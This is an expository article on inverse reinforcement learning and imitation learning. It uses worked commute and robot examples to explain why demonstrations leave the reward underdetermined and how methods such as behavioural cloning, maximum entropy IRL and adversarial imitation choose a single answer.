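# Learning from demonstrations: inferring a distribution over rewards or recovering a single reward or policy

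## Policies, rewards and what can be learned from demonstrations

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learning system learns a skill, or infers someone's preferences, from records of an expert at work. The expert is usually a person but can be an existing control program. Engineers use this approach when a task is easier to show than to describe. Driving is a standard example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists it among the tasks for which it may be hard to write down the exact trade-off between competing aims.

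Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car that has to merge onto a crowded motorway. A designer might award a point for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and deduct one for each action that takes it further away. This reward leaves out how much room the car keeps in front and behind, so the designer adds terms and tunes them by trial and error. The designer can avoid this work by using recordings of drivers who already merge well.

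A system can use such recordings to copy the drivers' behaviour, to find one scoring rule that would explain the behaviour, or to compute how probable each of many scoring rules is. Stating the differences exactly requires some terms from the theory of sequential decisions.

### A commute as a decision process

A driver comes to the same fork every morning. The back road takes 20 minutes to reach work. The motorway entrance is 5 minutes away, and from there work is another 10 minutes if the traffic is moving. One morning in five there is a jam, and the driver can either sit in it for 40 minutes or leave by the first exit and arrive in 30.

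The usual model for a situation like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the fork, the clear motorway, the jammed motorway, the workplace) and a set of actions in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, the motorway turn leads to clear traffic with probability 0.8 and to a jam with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, however the driver got there. A reward function gives a number to each state or to each action in a state, which here is minus the minutes spent. Finally, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ.

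A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Take the motorway, but take the exit if the motorway is jammed" is a policy. The discounted return is the sum of the discounted rewards along a trip. With γ = 0.9, a clear morning on the motorway has a return of −5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14, and a jammed morning on which the driver takes the exit has a return of −5 + 0.9 × (−30) = −32.

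The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. If the driver leaves the motorway at the exit whenever there is a jam, the Q-value of the motorway turn is 0.8 × (−14) + 0.2 × (−32) = −17.6. If the driver sits out every jam, it is −19.4. The optimal Q-value assumes the best policy afterwards, so it is −17.6 for the motorway and −20 for the back road.

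A demonstration is a record of states and the actions the expert took in them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), allows demonstrations to be either whole trajectories, each with some context such as a description of the task, or separate state-action pairs. Neither format contains a reward. The log of the commute records that the driver took the exit, and perhaps how long the trip lasted, but an analyst has to infer whether the driver cares about travel time at all.

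### Three possible outputs

The first possible output is a policy, which behavioural cloning learns without using a reward function. The system treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and adjusts a model until its predictions match the record. If the commuter took the motorway on 46 of 50 mornings, a simple clone takes it with probability 0.92. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists the ALVINN project of 1988 among the method's early successes. In that project, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to drive a vehicle from camera images.

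The second possible output is a single reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations and an MDP without a reward, and infers a reward that explains what the expert did. Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the commuter these might be minutes, tolls and traffic lights, so the output would be a short list of weights. Other applications have far more parameters. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, a 2024 project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

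The third is a probability distribution over reward functions. An analyst starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward function is before seeing the trips, and uses the trips to update it to a posterior. For the commuter, the posterior might put probability 0.6 on a reward that counts only minutes and 0.3 on one that also penalises traffic lights, with the rest spread over other candidates. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a typical problem contains too little information to single out one answer. A point estimate, meaning a single reward or policy with no measure of its uncertainty, does not show that information is lacking.

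### From a reward to a policy, and back

Given a reward function, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, a computer can find the best policy without observing anyone. Write Q(s, a) for the optimal Q-value of action a in state s, R for the reward and P for the transition probabilities. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

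The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The unknown Q-values appear on both sides of the equation. One can solve it by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, substituting the result back in and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which is below 1, so the guesses converge to the only solution. In each state, the optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. Computing a policy this way is called planning.

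Planning for the commute works backwards from the workplace. The clear motorway is worth −10 and the jammed one −30, since taking the exit is better than queueing. At the fork, this gives optimal Q-values of −17.6 for the motorway and −20 for the back road. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam from 0.2 to 0.5. The motorway's optimal Q-value falls to −23, so the back road becomes the better choice. The driver's preferences have not changed, so planning again with the old reward function gives the right route, while a policy cloned from last year's behaviour would keep choosing the motorway. This is the main reason Arora and Doshi give for regarding rewards as more transferable than policies.

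The reward cannot be calculated from the policy in the same way. Suppose the analyst knows the whole policy, which is to take the motorway at the fork and exit if there is a jam. A reward of minus the number of minutes taken makes that policy optimal, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour would not determine the reward.

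Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the expert's policy depends on the reward. The commuter may always pick the best action, usually pick it but sometimes slip, or turn left out of habit. If the analyst assumed that the commuter was trying to do as badly as possible, the same trips would support the same reward with its sign reversed. Besides a behavioural model, the analyst needs either a rule for picking one of the rewards that remain or a way of keeping them all.

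### Two reasons to want a reward

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two uses of IRL. One is reward learning, where the goal is to learn the reward itself. For example, a biologist may want to know what an animal is pursuing, and a poker program can play better against a flawed human opponent if it can estimate how much that opponent values money or certain hands.

Economists have also used estimated preferences in this way. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show the effect of a cut. A model that only reproduced existing purchases would therefore have been of little use for predicting that effect. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), as described by Rawat and Rust, instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those owners would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax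 on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

In apprenticeship learning, the system uses the expert's actions to decide its own, and the reward is a means to a good policy, so the system could instead learn the policy directly. Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning the reward because it is usually a more compact and robust description of the task, and a system that has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. They conclude from this reasoning about the structure of the problem that IRL is likely to be the most effective method for apprenticeship learning. The main experiments in their paper compare IRL methods with one another, so they do not show that learning a reward works better than learning the policy directly.

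Reward learning and apprenticeship learning also call for different measures of error. The natural measure for reward learning is the distance between the true reward and the estimate. For apprenticeship learning, it is the policy loss, which is the difference in value between the best policy and the learned one under the true reward.

A large reward error may cause no policy loss, while a small one may cause some. If an analyst estimates every penalty in the commute at twice its true size, the reward error is large, but the planned route is the same and the policy loss is zero. If the analyst's only mistake is to value the back road at −17 instead of −20, the reward error is small, but the planner now chooses the wrong route. A system can therefore perform the task well while being badly wrong about what the expert wants, which matters if someone uses its reward function for another purpose.

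### Overlapping names

Whether a method infers a reward or a policy is a separate question from whether it is Bayesian or classical, though the two are easily confused. Bayesian and classical methods differ in how they treat uncertainty, since a Bayesian method starts from a prior and computes a posterior, while a classical method selects one answer by some other criterion. IRL infers a reward function by definition, so a classical IRL method that returns a point estimate is still inferring a reward, not a policy.

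The mistake is understandable because apprenticeship learning aims to produce a policy, and the reward may be only an intermediate step. A user of a Bayesian method can also reduce the posterior over rewards to a single reward function, either its mean or the MAP estimate, which is the reward function with the highest posterior density. One could also put a prior on policies and not model rewards at all.

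Authors also disagree about the umbrella terms. Gammelli and colleagues treat behavioural cloning and IRL as the two main branches of imitation learning, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of recent methods, also classes IRL as imitation learning. Rawat and Rust distinguish IRL from imitation learning, which infers no reward, and give "behavioral cloning", "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the latter. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, however, works through IRL. Control engineers tend to speak of a performance index or a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

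### Where the problem came from

Researchers studied the inverse question before it had its current name. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and its constraints and, in some simple cases, worked back to the criterion "function or functions" behind it. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what became known as inverse optimal control, the problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic loss. (Arora and Doshi describe inverse optimal control as learning a map from states to actions, which does not fit Kalman's statement of the problem.) Econometricians independently came to a similar problem through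 models of how people make choices over time, and Rawat and Rust trace the mathematical forms that the two fields now share.

Russell's three-page extended abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning. It posed the task of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given a model of the environment and measurements of the agent's sensory inputs and its behaviour in a variety of circumstances. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms, two for when the whole policy is known and a third for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded trajectories. Like Kalman, Ng and Russell first characterised every reward function for which a policy is optimal. They then used heuristics to choose one, favouring rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from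 its alternatives.

Ramachandran and Amir instead assigned probabilities to the candidate reward functions, using each of the expert's actions as evidence. They also proved that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case of this approach when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. In that case, the algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior, which favours reward functions with values near zero in most states.

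## Why demonstrations do not determine the reward

Very different reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. Suppose a robot works in a storeroom, a corridor and a charging bay, in a row from left to right. At each step it goes left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits an end wall. An operator always steers it right, so it stays in the bay once it gets there. The discount factor is 0.5.

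The operator might value time in the bay at 10 per step and time elsewhere at 0. That reward is one member of the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the expert's policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines this set separately for each behavioural model. If the expert always acts optimally, the set contains every reward function under which the expert's action has the highest or joint-highest optimal Q-value in each state the expert reaches.

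### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell turned this definition into inequalities that one can check. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives them from the Bellman equation for a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Let π(s) be the expert's action in state s, and let V(s) be the value of s, meaning the expected discounted return from following the expert's policy from there. The policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would improve on it:

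R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

R(s) appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is a comparison of destinations: the expert's action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The values themselves depend on the reward through V = R + γP_πV, where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Solving for V and substituting it gives Ng and Russell's condition, in which P_a is the matrix for taking action a everywhere:

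(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

In the robot example, R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards of the storeroom, corridor and bay. Under the operator's policy, the bay has value 2R₃, the corridor R₂ + R₃ and the storeroom R₁ + (R₂ + R₃)/2. The condition reduces to two inequalities, R₃ ≥ R₂ and R₁ ≤ (R₂ + R₃)/2. Rewards of 0, 0 and 10 satisfy both. So do rewards of 4, 0 and 10, which would mean the operator likes the storeroom quite well but leaves it for something better.

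The all-zero reward always satisfies the condition, since R = 0 makes the left-hand side zero. Requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than every alternative excludes this reward, but does not help much, since rewards of 0, 0 and 0.001 still pass.

### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies every Q-value by the same number, so the best action in each state stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from an optimal expert's behaviour whether the bay is worth 10 or 1,000.

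Adding a constant c to the reward of every step also leaves behaviour unchanged if the task never ends, because it raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ). It can change behaviour if the task ends and the expert's choices affect how soon. The commuter in the previous section reaches work in one action by the back road, with a Q-value of −20, and in two by the motorway, with a Q-value of −17.6. Subtracting 10 from the reward of every action lowers these values to −30 and −36.6, so the back road becomes the better route.

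A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number, called a potential, to each state. Along a path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it one step later. Only the starting state's potential remains, so the return from every action available in s falls by Φ(s), and the order of the actions does not change.

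If the reward is 10 per step in the bay and the three rooms have potentials of 0, 12 and 30, staying in the bay earns 10 + 0.5 × 30 − 30 = −5 instead of 10.

| Room | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | left | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Storeroom | right | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Corridor | left | 0 | −12 | 2.5 | −9.5 |
| Corridor | right | 0 | 3 | 10 | −2 |
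| Bay | left | 10 | −14 | 15 | −15 |
| Bay | right | 10 | −5 | 20 | −10 |

Under both rewards, going right is worth 2.5 more than going left in the storeroom, 7.5 more in the corridor and 5 more in the bay. But someone reading the shaped rewards might conclude that the operator dislikes the bay and stays there only because leaving is worse.

Adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to shaping with the same potential in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires terminal states to have zero potential. A non-zero constant potential violates this requirement, which is why adding the constant changed the commuter's route.

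Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive scaling and shaping preserve optimal policies in every environment, and that any other change may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result on additive changes to cases where certain facts about the transitions are known. If the analyst knows the transitions completely, many more changes preserve optimal policies. For example, the penalty for going left in the corridor could be 12,000 instead of 12, and an optimal operator would still go right.

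### Experts who sometimes take the worse action

Occasional mistakes make the operator's behaviour more informative. In the Boltzmann rationality model, which Ramachandran and Amir used, the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's optimal Q-value and β is the rationality coefficient. With β = 0.4, the operator in the storeroom goes right e^(0.4 × 2.5) ≈ 2.7 times as often as left. An analyst who knows β can take the logarithm of this ratio and divide by β to recover the difference of 2.5 between the two Q-values.

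The all-zero reward no longer fits, because under it the operator would go left and right equally often. Doubling the reward no longer fits either, because it would raise the ratio to about 7.4. If β is also unknown, the analyst can recover only the product of β and the reward. Shaping still goes undetected, because it doesn't change the differences between Q-values within a state.

Many recent methods use a related model, the entropy-regularised expert. This expert maximises the reward plus λ times the entropy of the choices, where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, with λ in the role of 1/β and Q-values that include the future entropy bonuses. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit such a policy. One can choose any value v(s) for every state, and exactly one reward function then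 makes the observed policy optimal with those values:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The robot has three rooms and two actions, so its reward consists of six numbers. The policy gives only one independent probability per room, which leaves three numbers undetermined. In general, the number of undetermined values equals the number of states. An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the state it leads to, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two. Setting every v(s) to zero gives R = λ log π, which is just the policy rewritten as a reward.

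Some analysts reduce this freedom by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues proved that, for an entropy-regularised expert, this assumption can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, the result requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the expert can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The three rooms meet this requirement.

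The assumption may still be false. Suppose the operator also wants to limit wear on the robot's wheels, so the true reward includes a penalty for every move between rooms. A reward that depends only on the room can reproduce the operator's choices exactly, so the analyst would see no sign of an error and would mistake the penalty for a preference among rooms.

### Adding a second environment, a second discount factor or a deadline

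Observing the same preferences under other conditions can also narrow the feasible set. Suppose a second operator has the same reward function as the first but a discount factor of 0.9, and also keeps the robot in the bay. The original reward of 10 per step in the bay explains this behavior. The shaped reward does not, because its potentials cancel only under the discount factor used to construct them. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 5 on every step in the bay adds up to −50, so a planner using the shaped reward would instead return the robot to the storeroom and leave it there, for a total of −24.8.

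Cao and colleagues proved a general version for entropy-regularised experts. If two experts share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two problems differ enough. The precise requirement, which they call "value-distinguishing", is that no non-constant choice of free values for one expert changes the reward in the same way as a non-constant choice for the other. For the robot, any second discount factor meets this requirement. If the two problems are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

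Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a system that acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever it acts suboptimally by that person's standards. Cao and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that demonstrations in suitably chosen environments determine a state-only reward except for its scale and an additive constant. The scale stays unknown because the model includes no entropy bonus.

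A deadline can also help determine the reward within one environment. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied an entropy-regularised expert who makes a fixed number of decisions in a deterministic environment with one starting state. This expert follows each possible trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities gives the difference between their total rewards. Kim and colleagues call a reward weakly identifiable if the expert's behaviour determines these differences, and strongly identifiable if it also determines the differences in reward between individual state-action pairs.

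Recovering individual rewards from the totals requires solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per trajectory. The system has a unique solution only if the trajectories combine the state-action pairs in sufficiently different ways. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to a known reward at the end. Under their conditions, three decisions are enough for the robot if it starts in the storeroom. The assumption that the reward stays the same over time is essential. At the last decision, the only later reward the expert has to consider is the known final one, so comparing late choices with early ones helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones.

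Randomness in the environment can make it impossible to infer the reward from demonstrations. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment where every action leads to a uniformly random next state. One state may be worth 10 more than the others, but the expert cannot reach it more often by choosing different actions, so it acts at random with or without that bonus.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

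Skalse and colleagues extended this analysis to several kinds of evidence. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which allows another harmless change, S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Turning onto the motorway gives the commuter a reward of −5 whether the motorway is clear (probability 0.8) or jammed (0.2). Changing the reward to −15 when it is clear and +35 when it is jammed keeps the average at −5, so the commuter would behave the same way.

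The table gives their results for one known environment and unlimited data.

| What the analyst knows | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| Q-values of a known policy | S′-redistribution |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert | S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| Trajectories of such an expert | The same, plus the reward of any transition the expert cannot reach |
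| Policy of an optimal expert who uses all the optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Trajectories of that optimal expert | The same, plus almost any change in states the expert never visits |

The last row includes "almost" because the reward for entering an unvisited state cannot be so high that the expert would have gone there.

These theorems cover finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm's positions and speeds are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for entropy-regularised experts to very general spaces, including continuous ones, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two reward functions produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping plus changes on state-action pairs that the expert encounters with probability zero.

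They also derived a test for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The test takes the best achievable value, including the entropy bonus, and computes the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The combinations of weights that demonstrations cannot determine are exactly the directions in which this matrix is zero. These directions do not depend on the true weights, so an analyst who knows the environment can find them before collecting any demonstrations.

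### Two kinds of uncertainty

An analyst with a finite record can only estimate the expert's policy. Cao and colleagues do this by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and the estimate converges to the true policy as long as the expert keeps returning to every state. The estimate has sampling error, which shrinks with more demonstrations. For the operator with β = 0.4, 100 visits to the storeroom give the Q-value difference of 2.5 with a standard error of about 0.6, and 10,000 visits reduce that error to about 0.06.

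The demonstrations do not help the analyst choose between the original reward and the shaped one, since both imply a difference of exactly 2.5. This uncertainty comes from the structure of the problem and remains even when the analyst knows the policy perfectly. Reducing it requires a different kind of evidence, such as behaviour in another environment, or a further assumption about the reward. Bayesian methods have the same limit, because demonstrations do not change the relative probability of two rewards that predict the same policy.

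Collecting more demonstrations may not cover the states missing from the first ones. If an optimal expert always starts in the corridor and goes right, it will never enter the storeroom, however many trips the analyst records. The analyst has to ask for demonstrations that start in the storeroom.

### When the ambiguity matters

Structural uncertainty is often harmless. If the robot will do the same job in the same rooms, the original and shaped rewards lead a planner to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates the ambiguity if every reward that fits the evidence gives the same result. They show that this holds for planning an optimal policy in the original environment, for most of the kinds of evidence they examined. The all-zero reward is not a counterexample because they assume that the expert uses every optimal action, which under a zero reward would mean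 every available action. Under Ng and Russell's weaker condition alone, the all-zero reward always fits the evidence, and a planner given that reward could do anything.

When transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can lead to the wrong choice. When roadworks raised the chance of a jam to 0.5, planning with the true reward switched the commuter to the back road, whose Q-value is −20. With the redistributed reward of −15 and +35, turning onto the motorway earns 10 on average, which raises the motorway's Q-value to −8, so the planner chooses the motorway despite the roadworks. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change. For any choice of expected rewards in the affected states and actions, some reward function produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

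That theorem requires rewards that can vary with the next state, but shaping can cause mistakes even when the reward is a single number for each state and action. Suppose the door from the storeroom to the corridor jams, and a new door on the left leads straight to the bay. The shaped reward in the first table gives 6 for going right in the storeroom, so a planner that uses the table would have the robot push at the jammed door forever. It would compute a value of 12 for pushing and −5 for taking the new door, while the true values are 0 and 10. Recomputing the shaping terms for the new layout would prevent the mistake, but the analyst does not know that the reward contains shaping terms.

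New constraints can also rule out the behaviour that the expert demonstrated. If the charging bay closes, a robot that tries to go right from the corridor stays in the corridor. Rewards of 4, 0 and 10 for the storeroom, corridor and charging bay would then send the robot to the storeroom, while rewards of 0, 4 and 10 would keep it in the corridor. Both sets of rewards fit the operator's demonstrations, which never required a choice between second-best rooms. Lazzati and Metelli argue that, without further information, a system facing this ambiguity needs an explicit criterion for choosing which policy to deploy.

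## Methods that return one policy or one reward

Methods that return a single answer differ mostly in how they handle the ambiguity about which reward explains the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning avoids this ambiguity by never inferring a reward. The other methods add a preference, for instance for wide margins, random behaviour or small rewards, to select one of the many possible answers.

### Behavioural cloning

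Behavioural cloning looks for the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write its objective as follows:

maximise, over policies π, the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs (s, a)

For the commuter's 50 mornings, the total log-probability is 46 log p + 4 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the motorway. It is highest at p = 0.92, the share of mornings on which the commuter took the motorway.

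Counting the demonstrator's choices works when the same situation recurs, as at a fork in the road, but two camera images are almost never identical, so engineers usually train a neural network. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained their cloned policies on 70 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs until the error on the other 30 per cent stopped falling.

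If actions are continuous, the learned policy depends on the choice of error measure. Osa and colleagues list several, including squared error. Suppose a driver steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, which would drive the car into the obstacle. A model that outputs a probability distribution over steering angles can represent both choices.

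Behavioral cloning needs no transition probabilities or simulator. But it gives little guidance about states missing from the demonstrations, where the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates. One wrong action can lead to such a state, and further errors may follow.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The optimality condition in the previous section leaves many rewards. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picks one by maximising a margin. In each state, the margin is the value of the state that the expert's action leads to, minus the value of the state that the best alternative leads to, with averages where transitions are random. The full problem is:

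maximise Σₛ (margin in s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state

Without the limit R_max, one could increase the margin without bound by scaling up the reward. The penalty λ favours simple rewards, which are non-zero in only a few states, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Because the values are linear in the rewards, a standard linear programming solver can find the reward.

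For the robot that always goes right, the three margins add up to 3R₃ − R₂ − 2R₁, where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are again the rewards of the storeroom, corridor and bay. With R_max = 10, the solution depends on λ:

| λ | Storeroom | Corridor | Bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operator behaves the same way in all four rows. The analyst's choice of λ determines whether the storeroom looks unpleasant or neutral, and a large enough λ produces the all-zero reward again. If the operator's true rewards were 4, 0 and 10, the analyst could not discover that the operator likes the storeroom with any value of λ.

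This version requires the expert's whole policy. For recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell's algorithm repeatedly finds a reward under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, then finds the best policy for that reward.

### Feature matching

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng keep this loop but change its goal. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), and try to match the expert's features without needing to recover the true weights.

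The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of each feature along a trajectory. Arora and Doshi give the usual estimate for an expert, the average of these totals over the recorded trajectories. Suppose the robot's features indicate which room it is in. An operator who starts in the storeroom and always goes right has μ = (1, 0.5, 0.5), since the discount factor is 0.5 and the robot reaches the bay on the second step. The value of a policy is w · μ(π), so rewards of w = (0, 0, 10) give this operator's policy a value of 5.

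Now suppose that the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, which are μ_E, and that the weights have norm at most 1. The difference in value between the two policies is

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The argument holds whichever w is the true one, so the guarantee covers every reward of this form. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without knowing the true reward.

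For example, a robot that waits one step in the storeroom before setting off has μ = (1.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is about 0.61 from the operator's. It loses 0.25 if the only reward is 1 per step in the bay. For weights of norm 1, the largest loss equals the distance of about 0.61, and it occurs when the weights point from the robot's μ towards the operator's. Multiplying the weights by 10 makes both losses ten times as large.

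Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give a version in which each weight lies between −1 and 1. The bound then uses the sum of the absolute feature differences, which here is 1.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, with norm at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
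3. If this margin is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The system draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each run. For the commuter, it could take the motorway on 92 per cent of mornings and the back road on the rest. The weights from the last round are a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that they resemble the expert's.

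The guarantee holds only if the features include everything the expert cares about. Suppose the features are minutes and tolls, but the commuter also avoids driving past a school. A route past the school with the same minutes and tolls would match perfectly, however much the commuter dislikes it. Ho and Ermon found that poor features can also ruin performance on the task itself. In their 2016 experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, feature matching consistently did worse than choosing actions at random.

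The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. A policy that matches the commuter's demonstrations would stay on the motorway during the roadworks described earlier, even though the commuter would switch to the back road.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Different patterns of behaviour can have the same feature expectations. Suppose that on Sundays, when there are no jams, the commuter has three routes of 20, 22 and 30 minutes, and the recorded trips average 22 minutes. The commuter could get this average by always taking the 22-minute route, or by taking the 20-minute route 80 per cent of the time and the 30-minute route the other 20 per cent.

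In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the features. It is as close to random as the match allows, so it adds as little as possible to what the demonstrations show. In a deterministic environment it has the form

P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where f(τ) is the feature total of trajectory τ, and Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

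The algorithm chooses w to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of the average log-probability is

(average features in the demonstrations) − (expected features under P(τ | w))

In the Sunday example, a weight of 0 on minutes makes the three routes equally likely, with an expected time of 24 minutes. The gradient is 22 − 24 = −2, so the algorithm lowers the weight. It stops at about −0.139, where the three probabilities are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12 and the expected time is 22 minutes. The gradient is zero exactly when the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's bound also applies.

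In larger problems, a computer cannot list every trajectory, so at each step it works backwards through the MDP to compute the policy for the current weights, then forwards to compute how often that policy visits each state.

This method returns one weight, −0.139, and the probabilities describe how a driver with that weight would behave. People often mistake these probabilities for a distribution over rewards. The 0.12 means that this driver takes the slow route on about one Sunday in eight, not that there is a 12 per cent chance the driver likes slow roads.

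Ten trips and 10,000 trips with the same average lead to the same weight and the same three probabilities, but the standard error of the weight is about 0.1 with ten trips and 0.003 with 10,000. More trips with the same average would narrow a distribution over rewards without changing the distribution over trajectories.

Random transitions cause a further difficulty. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives the natural extension, which multiplies each trajectory's exponential term by the probability of its transitions. However, normalising over whole trajectories makes the formula overstate the probability of lucky outcomes, as if the demonstrator could partly choose them. On the weekday commute, with a reward of −0.1 per minute and no discounting, it predicts that only about 4 per cent of motorway trips meet a jam, although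 the true figure is 20 per cent.

Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes this error by maximising the entropy of only the expert's choices and leaving the transition probabilities fixed. This gives the entropy-regularised expert described in the previous section.

### Adversarial imitation

These IRL methods solve a planning problem in each round, and feature matching also requires someone to choose good features. Ho and Ermon asked why a system should learn a reward if the aim is only to imitate.

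Ho and Ermon used the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They proved that inferring a reward and then planning with it is equivalent to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The IRL step's penalty on rewards determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the two measures must match exactly. If the rewards must be weighted sums of given features, with a weight vector of norm at most 1, the distance is the one in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

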